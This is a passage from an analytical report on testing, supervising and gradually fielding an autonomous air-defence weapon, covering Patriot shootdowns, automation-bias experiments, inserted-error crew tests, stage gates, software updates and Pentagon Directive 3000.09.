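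The Army had made this harder by cutting training time and using less experienced crews after 1991. It judged soldiers' readiness largely by whether they could carry out drills correctly. Hawley thought this produced crews who, like the software, coped with expected situations and failed in ambiguous ones. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. He also argued that, contrary to common belief, more automation doesn't require less expertise, because a supervisor must understand how the software reaches its decisions as well as how to run the system.

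After 2003 the Army accepted that the Patriot could make mistakes. It added oversight to the process of approving an engagement, put incidents like the two shootdowns into training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. The Air Force went further after the F/A-18 was lost, and barred Patriots from firing, even in self-defence, without an Air Force controller's approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order largely took the Patriots out of the war, though luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

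When Hawley wrote in 2017, training was not much longer than before, and the Army still moved people to other posts before they became proficient. Tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events didn't follow the script. Simulators helped less than one might expect, because the extreme situations that most need a human are also the hardest to train for. After 35 years with the Patriot, Hawley was no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision. He still supported automatic fire against saturation attacks, where operators who distrust the machine too much can also do harm.

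Hawley warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and an investigator later told him that his paper had predicted everything that went wrong. He is therefore a very good guide to the kinds of mistakes crews make. But his work doesn't give a value for d, because nobody recorded how many of the Patriot's errors crews caught. Hawley wrote that specialists can predict the kinds of errors much better than their number or timing.

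### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments can measure how often people accept a machine's mistakes (automation bias) and how often they reject its good advice (algorithm aversion). Recent studies of military decisions have found less automation bias than one might expect from Hawley's account.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on a task quite close to air defence. Participants judged from the shape of its wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they saw ten partly obscured aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds each. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source was said to have been extensively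 tested. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets changed their answer to follow a wrong recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, against 9.0 percent for the public. In only the rounds where the advice was wrong, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the source had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more. Training may explain the difference between the groups, but the experiment can't prove that, because the public had taken the survey three years earlier and got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 percent.

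The 8.3 percent covers only people who changed their answer, so it does not show that cadets would stop about 92 percent of a weapon's errors, which would be enough to meet the air-defence requirement. Someone who wrongly called the aircraft hostile at the start, and then heard the machine give the same answer, would also let the error through. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, they would have stopped closer to 70 percent of the errors, leaving about three per million.

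Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of the easier rounds, about the same as the public, and interpret this as widespread algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high. About half of the advice was correct, so rejecting correct advice in 44 percent of all these rounds would mean rejecting it nearly nine times in ten. Many of those cadets had presumably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

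*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of Israeli personnel by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a system that recommends targets to the military. Its abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 participants. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the machine than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautioned that this was one study with clear limitations.

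Operators who often reject a machine's recommendations may still be unable to tell which ones are wrong. An operator who refused 30 percent of all recommendations at random would stop 30 percent of the wrong attacks but would also let 30 percent of real missiles through. The Israeli experiments also concerned optional strikes, whereas a Patriot crew who thought a missile was coming at them had a strong reason to approve firing.

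Other experiments found much more harmful effects. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in two simulations identified people as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20 percent. They were less willing to change their minds about people they had identified as allies than about those they had identified as enemies, so they may resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to hold fire. This resistance would help an air-defence crew that had already recognised an aircraft as friendly, but not one that first saw it displayed as hostile.

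The largest effect comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

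If air-defence operators did no better than the inexperienced radiologists, they would stop about 20 percent of the machine's errors, and eight wrong engagements per million would get through. If they did as well as the very experienced radiologists, more than five would still get through. Rating a mammogram is a different kind of decision, and the AI was simulated. But radiologists are trained professionals, and they had far more reason to be suspicious than an operator who sees one error every few years, because 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong.

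The cadets may have done better because they had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* also reports that performance in face-matching experiments dropped steeply when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces the problem. An air-defence display could hide the software's classification until the operator has entered their own. This might be practical for a single doubtful track, but it would slow the crew down in a large attack.

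Better software could make supervision worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an upgrade halved the air-defence system's errors from ten to five per million, but operators became more trusting and stopped 70 percent of them instead of 90, wrong engagements would rise from 1 to 1.5 per million.

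Ignoring the machine can also be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues count the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion because its crew rejected correct information from their combat system before shooting down an airliner. Ding describes a poorly designed altitude display, which suggests that the crew may have misread the system rather than distrusted it. Another possibility is that people sometimes give the machine's data no weight at all, as researchers suggested after observing moral decisions about lethal force in simulations for the Australian Army Research Centre.

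### What Petrov's decision proves

Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to dismiss a Soviet warning of five incoming missiles shows what an operator needs to overrule a machine. He had a reason for doubt from outside the warning system, since a real first strike would hardly consist of so few missiles. His job was also to report an attack, not launch a reply, so he could call the alarm false without leaving his own post undefended. Ground radars later showed no missiles, which supported his judgement.

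The Patriot crew had neither advantage, because an anti-radiation missile aimed at their own radar was an attack they might expect. Petrov was also lucky that the fault showed only five missiles. If it had shown several hundred, he would have lost his best reason to doubt the warning.

One success gives almost no information about how often operators succeed. An operator who catches only 5 percent of errors still has a 5 percent chance of catching the one he meets, so at the 95 percent confidence level used in the rule of three, one catch out of one rules out only detection rates below 5 percent. Petrov is also famous because he was right. If the missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have delayed the warning. He said in later interviews that he had not been certain, and that colleagues with a purely military training might have passed the alarm on. A force that wants to know what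 its own crews would do needs to test many crews on many errors.

### A test with inserted errors

Real errors are too rare to provide that evidence. Even with 60 units in service, the air-defence system would need about 500 days to make 30 of them. Testers can produce 30 in a few weeks by putting realistic errors into exercises:

1. Choose the errors from the fault tree or STPA, from past accidents and from mistakes the software has made in simulation. Some should leave the crew a way to discover the truth, such as a flight plan, and some should not, in roughly the proportions expected in service.
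2. Disconnect the launchers, and let someone outside the crew end the exercise if a real threat appears. Then feed each error through the normal display, so that the crew see the same symbol, flight path and missing IFF reply that a real error would produce.
3. Give no warning. Crews may know that exercises sometimes contain errors, but not which ones do.
4. Record whether the crew stopped the attack, how long they took, how many launches came first and what information changed their minds. Include real threats too, and record how many the crew refused to engage.
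5. Vary the workload from a quiet night to a saturation attack. Separately, vary the rarity of errors, from one a shift to one every few months.
6. Set the pass mark before the first exercise.

The test must include real threats, because a crew could pass a test made only of errors by refusing to fire at anything. It should measure both the share of errors the crew stopped and the share of real threats they wrongly refused. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues that something is wrong and interpret them. It therefore also helps to know whether a crew missed the cue or saw it and explained it away. A better display may help crews who miss cues, while those who explain them away probably need different training.

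Whether a stop counts as a catch also depends on when it happens. An operator who stops the unit after a minute has limited the damage but not prevented it. A stop should count toward the 90 percent target only if the crew halts the attack before the first launch or, if the weapon allows it, destroys the interceptor in flight, as Hawley says the Patriot does. Testers should record later stops separately to check whether the 60 seconds assumed for damage potential is realistic.

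If test errors come close together, crews will look better at catching them than they are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The samples are small and the work is different, but the results suggest that the added vigilance after a failure can fade very quickly. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, so testers shouldn't treat crews' ratings of their own performance as a measurement.

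To show with 95 percent confidence that crews stop at least 90 percent of the weapon's errors, a test must include 29 errors and the crews must catch them all, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Allowing one miss raises the number of errors needed to 46, and allowing two raises it to 61. The errors should be spread over many crews, since 29 catches by one excellent crew would be little evidence of how the others perform. Each important condition also needs its own test, because crews that do well on quiet nights may do badly under saturation.

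Even crews who catch 95 percent of errors would catch all 29 errors in the test only 23 percent of the time. If the force retrains crews who fail and repeats the test until they pass, they may pass by luck. Crews who still catch exactly 90 percent of errors have about a 13 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. After a failed test, the force should change the display, the training or the weapon's role, and then test the crews again with errors they haven't seen.

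A successful test could save a great deal of time. If the force has shown that crews stop 90 percent of errors, it needs to show only that the software makes no more than 10 errors per million, which takes 300,000 friendly tracks without one instead of 3 million. Ten units could collect those in 300 days instead of about eight years. (The errors that crews catch count against the software here, and because each result has its own 5 percent chance of being wrong, confidence in the combined claim is only about 90 percent.)

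The saving depends on inserted errors being as hard to catch as real ones, and no exercise can fully reproduce an error that a crew meets once in eight years. Testers can check whether crews catch a smaller share of errors as the errors become rarer. If crews catch 95 percent of errors that come once a shift, 85 percent of those that come once a week and 75 percent of those that come once a month, the figure in service is probably lower still. The force could respond by continuing to insert errors after the weapon enters service, much as airport security staff are shown false images of weapons in X-rays of luggage. Crews would then meet errors often enough to keep looking for them. But they might also mistake a real attack for a test, so the force should insert errors only when another unit is covering the same airspace.

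### The dispute over combat speed

In 2026, supporters and critics of military AI disagreed over whether human supervision could work at all at the pace of combat. ARI argued that oversight with a human on the loop "collapses under realistic operational conditions", because operators trust the machine, have too little time and can't think at its speed. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

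Pentagon officials cited the same speed as a reason to revise the rules. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, telling a Senate hearing in May that the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of its launch. He expected policy to allow for different levels of risk in different weapons. A person would have very little time to authorise anything in that interceptor's case, so its software would have to meet the requirement almost entirely on its own.

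Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different jobs. Much of the evidence about speed concerns systems that suggest targets to headquarters, where people may have minutes or hours to decide. Kahn and colleagues report that the American system Maven let 20 people match the targeting performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. They also think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge each target were probably wrong. Shereshevsky, who found no automation bias, still worries about volume. In his illustration, human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could suggest 50 a day. One person checking 50 targets in a ten-hour shift would have 12 minutes for each, which is a heavy workload but allows far more time than the one minute the Patriot crew had.

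An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) argued that automation bias is the wrong diagnosis. It described a "triage trap", in which the system filters out the alternatives and shows a commander only the best target. More time to decide would not help much, because the commander has nothing to compare the target with. The same could happen in air defence if the display showed "anti-radiation missile" without showing that a descending aircraft was almost as likely. This is a good reason to test different displays with the same inserted errors. If crews catch many more errors when they can see the second most likely classification, the problem lay in the display.

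In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, described a failure of his own judgement in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thought AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but that a machine should not make the decision in close ground combat, where so much depends on reading people's intentions. He accepted that autonomous weapons might work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace.

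His example supports machine advice at least as well as it supports human control. It also resembles the F/A-18 shootdown, in which several reports also agreed but were wrong. Structured airspace is less simple than he suggests, since both aircraft the Patriots destroyed were in airspace that the coalition controlled.

None of the experiments described here tested trained air-defence crews with rare errors at combat speed, so they don't show whether supervision collapses under those conditions. A test with inserted errors could show at what point supervision of a particular weapon begins to fail. Suppose crews stopped 90 percent of errors at normal workload but only 20 percent during a saturation attack. If 5 percent of friendly tracks and 5 percent of the software's errors came during such attacks, the overall rate would be 1.35 wrong engagements per million, and the system would fail its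 requirement. The share of errors would probably be higher, because the software is most likely to be wrong in the crowded skies and jamming that come with such attacks.

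## Setting the stages and the conditions for moving between them

If a force finds that its crews catch far fewer errors during a saturation attack than on a quiet night, it can field the weapon for quiet nights first and hold back the uses it can't yet justify. Someone then has to write down what the weapon may do in each stage and what evidence would allow it to do more.

### What a stage can widen

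A force can widen a stage by adding units or by changing where, how long and how freely the weapon operates.

| What widens | Narrow | Wide | Main new danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 2 | 60 | A shared fault does more damage |
| Area | One region | Any theatre | Terrain, interference and flight patterns that nobody has tested |
| Duration | 30 days | Years | Worn parts, new crews, rare conditions |
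| Target types | Ballistic missiles | Anti-radiation missiles and aircraft | Targets that resemble friendly aircraft |
| People nearby | Closed airspace | Civil and friendly traffic | More aircraft to hit by mistake |
| Firing authority | Approval for each attack | Supervised automatic fire | No check before the first launch |
| Lost communications | Cease fire | Keep firing | Crews decide without outside information |

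Fielding more units, or fielding them for longer, adds risk but also adds evidence, because the units encounter more friendly tracks. Letting them fire automatically adds risk without increasing the number of tracks. By the earlier estimates of damage potential, 60 units whose crews approve each attack can do no more harm than 10 that fire under supervision. It therefore makes sense to field most of the units before letting any fire automatically.

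Adding units also changes the operating conditions. The Patriot's ghost tracks appeared when radars worked close together, so a first stage with two units hundreds of miles apart could not have produced one. The first two units should be placed close together, even though they will then defend less ground. They may also have to work beside batteries from other manufacturers. When it announced its report *Lessons in Learning*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) pointed out that human crews can coordinate through training, intuition and conversation, whereas developers have to program coordination into autonomous systems in advance.

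Expanding one condition of use at a time makes a failure much easier to explain. Suppose the air-defence software puts a wrong label on one friendly track in 1,000 and soon corrects it. Ten units would make about 90 of these errors in 90 days. If the force then moved them to a busier region and counted 130 in the next 90 days, the increase would be unlikely to be chance, and the move would be the most likely cause. If it had also changed the crews' shifts and the radar settings, nobody could tell which change caused the increase. The method is much weaker for wrong engagements, because ten units would probably have none in either period.

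Changing one condition at a time is also slow. Suppose a force with 60 units in service wants to relax the limits on their operating area, target types, surrounding traffic and loss of communications. Making these four changes in turn, at 90 days each, would take nearly a year. The force could instead divide the units into five groups of 12, make a different change in each of four groups and leave the fifth unchanged for comparison. After 90 days, each group would have followed 108,000 friendly tracks.

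Neither approach does much about combinations of conditions, which caused the Patriot losses. Seven conditions that can each be narrow or wide make 128 combinations, and a force that widens them one after another passes through only eight. The others are best tried in simulation. Statisticians can often choose a small set of tests that describes performance across all the conditions, a technique called design of experiments. But Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, warned that this works only if not too many conditions matter and testers know which ones do and where performance might change abruptly. They doubted that all three requirements would hold for autonomous systems, and wanted testers to use tools that actively search for problems.

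### A stage plan for the air-defence system

The invented air-defence system had two stages before full fielding. A fuller plan adds simulation and shadow running before the first live missile. In shadow running, the software makes decisions without firing, and testers compare them with the correct decisions. The plan also fields all 60 units before introducing automatic fire.

Throughout, the force keeps the units in one region away from civil air corridors and allows them to attack only missiles. It leaves its older batteries in place so it can withdraw the new units without leaving anyone undefended. In the table, a false request is any request from the software for permission to fire at a friendly aircraft, whether or not the crew grants it.

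| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Cap on wrong engagements | Who decides | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and test range | Simulator reproduces known accidents; a named person has fixed or accepted each known hazard | 0 | Test office | Live results that contradict the simulator |
| Shadow running: 60 radars, 50 days | No decision to fire at a friendly aircraft in 300,000 tracks; crews stop 29 inserted errors out of 29 | 0 | Test office | Any decision to fire at a friendly aircraft |
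| One: 2 units, 30 days, approval for each attack | Complete records; successful rehearsal of a withdrawal | 2 | Safety board | 1 false request |
| Two: 10 units, 90 days, approval for each attack | Minor errors no more common than in shadow running; new crews pass the inserted-error test | 10 | Safety board | 3 false requests |
| Three: 60 units, 90 days, approval for each attack | No false request in 540,000 tracks | 60 | Head of the service, if the board agrees | 10 false requests |
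| Four: 10 units may fire bursts of four in large attacks, 90 days | Crews refuse to renew wrong bursts in exercises | 90 | Head of the service, if the board agrees | A burst outside the permitted conditions |
| Five: all 60 units may fire such bursts | No further gate, but testing continues | 240 | | A burst outside the permitted conditions |

By the end of shadow running, the force already has statistical evidence that its software makes no more than 10 errors per million and that its crews stop 90 percent of them, which meets the requirement. The two small live stages add few tracks to that evidence. They are meant to test how real interceptors, maintenance and tired crews perform, and to limit the harm if that evidence is misleading.

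The caps assume that every unit fails at once and that crews who approve each attack recognise a mistake after one launch. In stage one, the force could set a firmer cap by loading only four interceptors in each unit. Then, even if both crews approved every request, they could hit no more than eight aircraft.

Software that makes exactly 10 errors per million, the most the plan allows, would reach each limit on false requests about 5 or 6 percent of the time. Software that makes 30 per million would reach the limit 16 percent of the time in stage one, 51 percent in stage two and 96 percent in stage three. The early limits are therefore worth having, but they would often miss software three times worse than allowed. If the system made between one and nine false requests in stage three, it would stay in that stage, with crews approving each attack.

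A single wrong engagement in stage three should stop all 60 units immediately, because the same fault may be about to appear in the others. It wouldn't prove that the rate is too high, since a system that exactly meets the requirement would have a 42 percent chance of at least one during the stage. Investigators can decide later whether the system returns to stage two, to shadow running or to the designers.

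Moving back should be easier than moving forward. Any crew or local commander should be able to stop a unit or return it to a narrower role, while only the safety board or the head of the service can widen its role. Neither the programme's manager nor the commander who wants the weapon should control the board. The Navy's submarine safety programme follows a similar principle when it uses auditors from outside the construction programme. (The official approvals that a real American weapon needs come on top of these gates.)

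Crews also need to rehearse the return to an earlier stage, which can be dangerous if nobody has tried it. After one of the US Army's Patriots shot down the British Tornado, the Army's hurried move to standby seems to have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. A rehearsal would show whether crews know which settings to change and whether the older batteries can take over.

Stage four needs the most caution, because it removes the check before the first launch. Let m be the number of errors the software makes per million friendly tracks, and s the share of friendly tracks that appear during automatic fire. If crews otherwise stop 90 percent of errors, then

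**wrong engagements per million = m × (0.1 × (1 − s) + s)**

If stage three ends without a false request, the 95 percent upper bound on m is about 5.6. At that rate, the system can meet its requirement if no more than 9 percent of friendly tracks appear during automatic fire. If errors are ten times as common in large attacks, the limit falls below 1 percent. (The calculation includes only the first launch of each burst.) The force should therefore define a large attack narrowly and switch automatic fire off as soon as the attack ends.

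### What shadow running reveals

Shadow running temporarily removes the conflict between learning about rare failures and limiting their harm, because nothing can fire. The force therefore has no reason to start with two units. It could connect the software to 60 radars at once and collect as much data in 50 days as the ten units of stage two would in 300. If radars already in service are similar enough, it might not even have to build the new units first.

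An error in shadow running kills no one, so the force can also allow one. It would have to decide this beforehand and extend the run to about 474,000 tracks, or 79 days, to support the same claim.

For this comparison, testers need an accurate record of what each aircraft was, from a source that neither the software nor the crew used at the time, such as the position recorder on each friendly aircraft. Comparing the software with the crew isn't enough, because the Patriot's software and crew both misidentified the Tornado. Testers should also log the first moment the software would have launched, because the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado a little later, and a log of final classifications would then have recorded that track as correct.

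Some failures can't appear while the launchers are disconnected. The trial doesn't test how the software handles the effects of its own launches, such as debris on the radar, a neighbouring battery that mistakes the interceptor for a threat, or friendly pilots who suddenly dive. A fault in the launch controls may also stay hidden. The order to "ready" that Scharre blames for the F/A-18 shootdown would have had no visible effect with the launcher disconnected. An enemy has little reason to reveal its jamming against a weapon that can't yet shoot. Adding radars also doesn't extend a 50-day trial beyond the conditions of those 50 days, which may all be in summer.

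### Refusals and near misses

Once crews approve live attacks, their refusals provide similar evidence. If the software makes 10 errors per million and crews stop 90 percent of them, the force gets nine harmless warnings for each wrong engagement. With 60 units, that is about 20 refusals and two aircraft wrongly attacked each year.

But a small number of refusals can be misleading. If crews stop only 20 percent of errors, the same software produces about four refusals a year and 18 wrong engagements. Less careful crews would make the software look better in a short early stage, when there may be no wrong engagements yet. Investigators therefore have to establish what every target was, including those the crew approved. They should also record when a crew marks an aircraft as friendly by hand before the software asks to fire, since this hides an error that would have mattered in automatic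 mode.

The record of near misses should include IFF failures without a cockpit warning, unexpected firing modes, false tracks, and cases where two units reported the same nonexistent missile, even when they don't lead to a request to fire. The weapon can log most of these automatically. Only the crew can report that they misread a display or nearly pressed the wrong switch, and they are unlikely to do so if the report will count against them. A force could promise not to punish honest mistakes that crews report promptly, and let people outside the crews' chain of command read the reports.

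Refusals become a poorer guide when crews supervise attacks instead of approving each one, because they may not look at every target. The software also has less time to correct itself when it doesn't have to wait for approval. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, thought that forces would be more likely to trust autonomous systems that people partly control most of the time, or that have already shown they can work alone. People may well come to trust a weapon in this way, but a good record with human approval is evidence about the crew and the software together, so the force needs separate evidence about the software before it removes the approval.

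This is a good reason to continue shadow running after live service begins. While crews approve each attack, a second copy of the software can record what automatic mode would have done and when. The force would then have evidence about stage four before it begins, although that evidence would not include the effects of real automatic launches.

### The Pentagon's guidebook and the CNAS report

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) offers advice to test teams and is not a directive. It recommends testing one component first, such as a camera and the software that finds targets in its pictures, then larger assemblies, and eventually the whole system alongside others.

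At each size, testers would first run huge numbers of cheap simulations to find where the software easily succeeds and where it certainly fails, so they can reserve expensive live tests for the uncertain cases. If a live result contradicts the simulations, the cause is usually a flaw in the model, which testers repair before repeating the simulations and moving on. They can also scale up the hardware in steps. Software for an autonomous aircraft might fly first on a foam hobby plane, then on a small drone and a specially adapted fighter, and only then on the aircraft it was written for.

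The guidebook also suggests certifying a system for one task at a time and withholding permission for any task not backed by enough evidence. For the air-defence system, firing with approval and firing in bursts would be separate tasks. This supports the general structure of the stage plan, but the guidebook leaves the thresholds to each programme.

Another recommendation is run-time assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the weapon and can override it. If the weapon goes outside set limits, the monitor puts it into a safe condition. When testers have validated such a monitor, the Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the rest of the software, because the monitor should contain any mistakes that software makes. Engineers can also keep the same monitor when the main software changes.

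How much this helps depends on what the monitor has to identify. It can enforce a limit of four launches, a permitted sector of sky or a time limit without identifying anything. To enforce a rule against firing at friendly aircraft, it has to recognise them, and if it relies on the same radar and IFF as the main software, it may make the same mistake. The guidebook acknowledges that the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is hard to define and that the monitor needs its own testing. A safe fallback is also harder to find in air defence, because a battery that stops firing during a missile attack could get its own crew killed, whereas an autonomous aircraft may be able to level off and fly home.

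According to the guidebook, testing should continue after fielding, partly because many of the worst failures are so rare. It recommends constant monitoring of the weapons in service, regular exercises in difficult conditions, and "red teams" that try to make the weapon fail. Tate and Sparrow similarly wanted programmes to accumulate evidence throughout development instead of relying on one convincing test at the end. Continued testing is expensive and can interrupt operations. Some failures will also be discovered only after they have affected someone, so the damage cap still matters in stage five.

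CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a broader set of recommendations for testing military AI, advises programme offices to keep working with testers and operators to revise their performance measures, since good technical scores may not mean good results in the field. It also recommends that the department provide shared, validated simulation tools. An advantage of using these tools at a gate is that the contractor doesn't supply the simulator used to test its own weapon.

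CNAS also argued that test-safety rules should recognise that uncrewed systems put lives at risk in different ways from crewed ones, which could make testing more efficient. That is reasonable for a drone over an empty range, but it is a poor argument for relaxing the rules on an air-defence launcher, because the people most at risk from the launcher's mistakes are in aircraft.

### What happens when the software changes

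The period from the start of shadow running to the end of stage four lasts at least 350 days. If the developers release a new version every 90 days, the system will go through almost four versions in that time, and the version that enters stage four may not have been used in stage one.

Frequent updates also limit how low an error rate a force can demonstrate by counting errors. In 90 days, 60 units follow 540,000 friendly tracks. If none produces an error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5.6 errors per million tracks. If crews stop 90 percent of errors, that bound is low enough to meet the requirement of one wrong engagement per million. Without the crews, it is more than five times too high, and the force would have to leave one version unchanged for 500 days to reach the required bound. A force that updates its software every 90 days therefore can't use these counts alone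 to justify removing the human check.

Refusing to update would keep known faults in service and give an enemy longer to exploit them. The Patriot's timing error was known but still in service when a Scud hit Dhahran.

A weapon that kept learning in service would be even harder to assess. The guidebook warns that such a weapon's performance may drift and that it may forget its training for rare but important situations. If its behaviour could change every day, 60 units would gather only 6,000 tracks on each day's version, giving a bound of 500 errors per million. The simplest precaution is to freeze the software in service and let it learn only in the laboratory.

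Whether earlier evidence about a weapon still applies after an update depends on what the update changed. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends code isolation, keeping safety-critical software separate so that a change elsewhere needs less testing. A correction to the maintenance records, for example, shouldn't affect which aircraft the weapon attacks. But the guidebook also warns that modular designs can hide connections between components, so someone has to demonstrate the separation. A small fault can spread far, as it did when F-22s lost their computers at the International Date Line.

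Testers can check many changes by replaying recorded radar data through the new version. After 500 days, 60 units would have recorded 3 million real friendly tracks, and a computer might process them in a few days. If the new version made the same decisions as the old one on all of them, testers would have a good case for applying the old version's evidence to the new one in those conditions. The test must include recordings that the developers didn't use to write the update, because they may have fitted it to the ones they did use. Replay also fails if the new version points the radar differently, because the recordings cover only the areas where the old version pointed it.

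A change to the display may leave the software's decisions unchanged, in which case all the evidence about m still holds. But it could make crews better or worse at catching errors, so they would have to take the inserted-error test again.

Suppose each update has a 2 percent chance of introducing a fault that causes 50 wrong engagements per million friendly tracks. That adds an average of one wrong engagement per million, which is all the requirement allows. With four updates a year, there is about an 8 percent chance that at least one will contain such a fault. Running the new version in shadow on all 60 units for ten days, while the old one controls the launchers, gives a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault.

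A careful force could run each new version in shadow for 50 days, which would again support the claim of no more than 10 errors per million. It could then install the version on two units, then on ten, and finally on the rest, so that a bad update wouldn't reach every launcher at once. The force would need to check that units running different versions work together properly. After a change to identification or launch control, units should go back to human approval of each attack until the new version has itself qualified for automatic fire.

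The 2017 text of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Tate and Sparrow quote, required regression testing of any changes after the initial operational test. Regression testing repeats earlier tests to check that a change hasn't damaged a critical safety feature. It is a sensible minimum, but it can find only the problems that somebody has written a test for.

### How a stage plan fails

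A fixed date for moving to the next stage is a bad sign, because the force may not have enough evidence by then. If faulty generators kept stage one's two units switched off for 20 of the 30 days, for example, the force would have only 2,000 friendly tracks by that date. The minimum lengths set for the stages above do no harm if the other conditions also apply.

The pressure to keep such promises can be strong. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* quotes Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, who warned that the race with China could lead the military to cut testing short and discover on the battlefield that its systems don't work. Tate and Sparrow add that standard estimates will always understate how long autonomous systems take to develop, because nobody knows how many rounds of redesign the systems will need. A date set at the beginning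 is therefore likely to be too early, even if everyone is honest.

The board should also worry if crews report no near misses. Software that makes 10 errors per million should produce about five false requests in stage three. If the crews reported none, the software might be much better than that, or the crews might not be recording false requests. The board can find out by comparing the crews' reports with the automatic logs and with the errors that testers inserted. Crews who fail to report inserted errors are probably missing real ones too.

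Counting near misses can discourage people from reporting them. In discussing how to write policy, the guidebook cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same problem arises when a commander's promotion depends on passing a gate with few false requests. The limits in the plan should therefore use the automatic logs, and the crews' own reports should be used only to find causes.

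Relaxing a criterion after a failure can quickly make it worthless. Suppose the software makes 10 errors per million tracks. It has a 5 percent chance of getting through 300,000 tracks of shadow running without an error. If the board is willing to dismiss one error as unrepresentative, the chance of passing rises to 20 percent, and if it is willing to dismiss two, the chance is 42 percent. The reasons for dismissing each error might sound convincing, especially if the developers have already repaired the fault, but the repaired software is a new version and should start its own count.

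The guidebook also warns against "fly-fix-fly", in which developers wait for a safety failure and then repair it. A stage plan can turn into this if the force uses the early stages instead of looking for hazards beforehand. Each repair then addresses the last accident, and the limits on the number of units affect only how many people an accident harms.

A board can have good reasons to change a criterion, as CNAS's advice on revising measures implies. For example, it might learn that counting false requests misses a dangerous kind of false track. It could add a new measure between stages, apply the old and new measures to the results it already has, and publish both before the next stage begins. If the system would pass only under the new measure, someone outside the programme should decide whether it moves on.

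## Meeting the rules for approval

A safety board inside the force can decide that a weapon has passed a gate, but an American weapon also needs approval from outside its programme. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets out the procedure. It describes in some detail what officials must check but gives very little guidance on how much evidence is enough. It may also exempt a weapon like the hypothetical air-defence system from the senior review, its most demanding step.

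### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The first review takes place while a design is still fairly cheap to change. But it may come late, because the study of aviation mishaps that Ding cites found that people make most safety-related decisions at the concept stage, before formal development.

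Stage one of the air-defence plan counts as fielding even though it involves only two units, so it would come after the second review. Shadow running probably would not count as fielding, because the launchers are disconnected and the purpose is to test the software.

Four kinds of use are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
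- supervised autonomous weapons that defend occupied bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against time-critical or saturation attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

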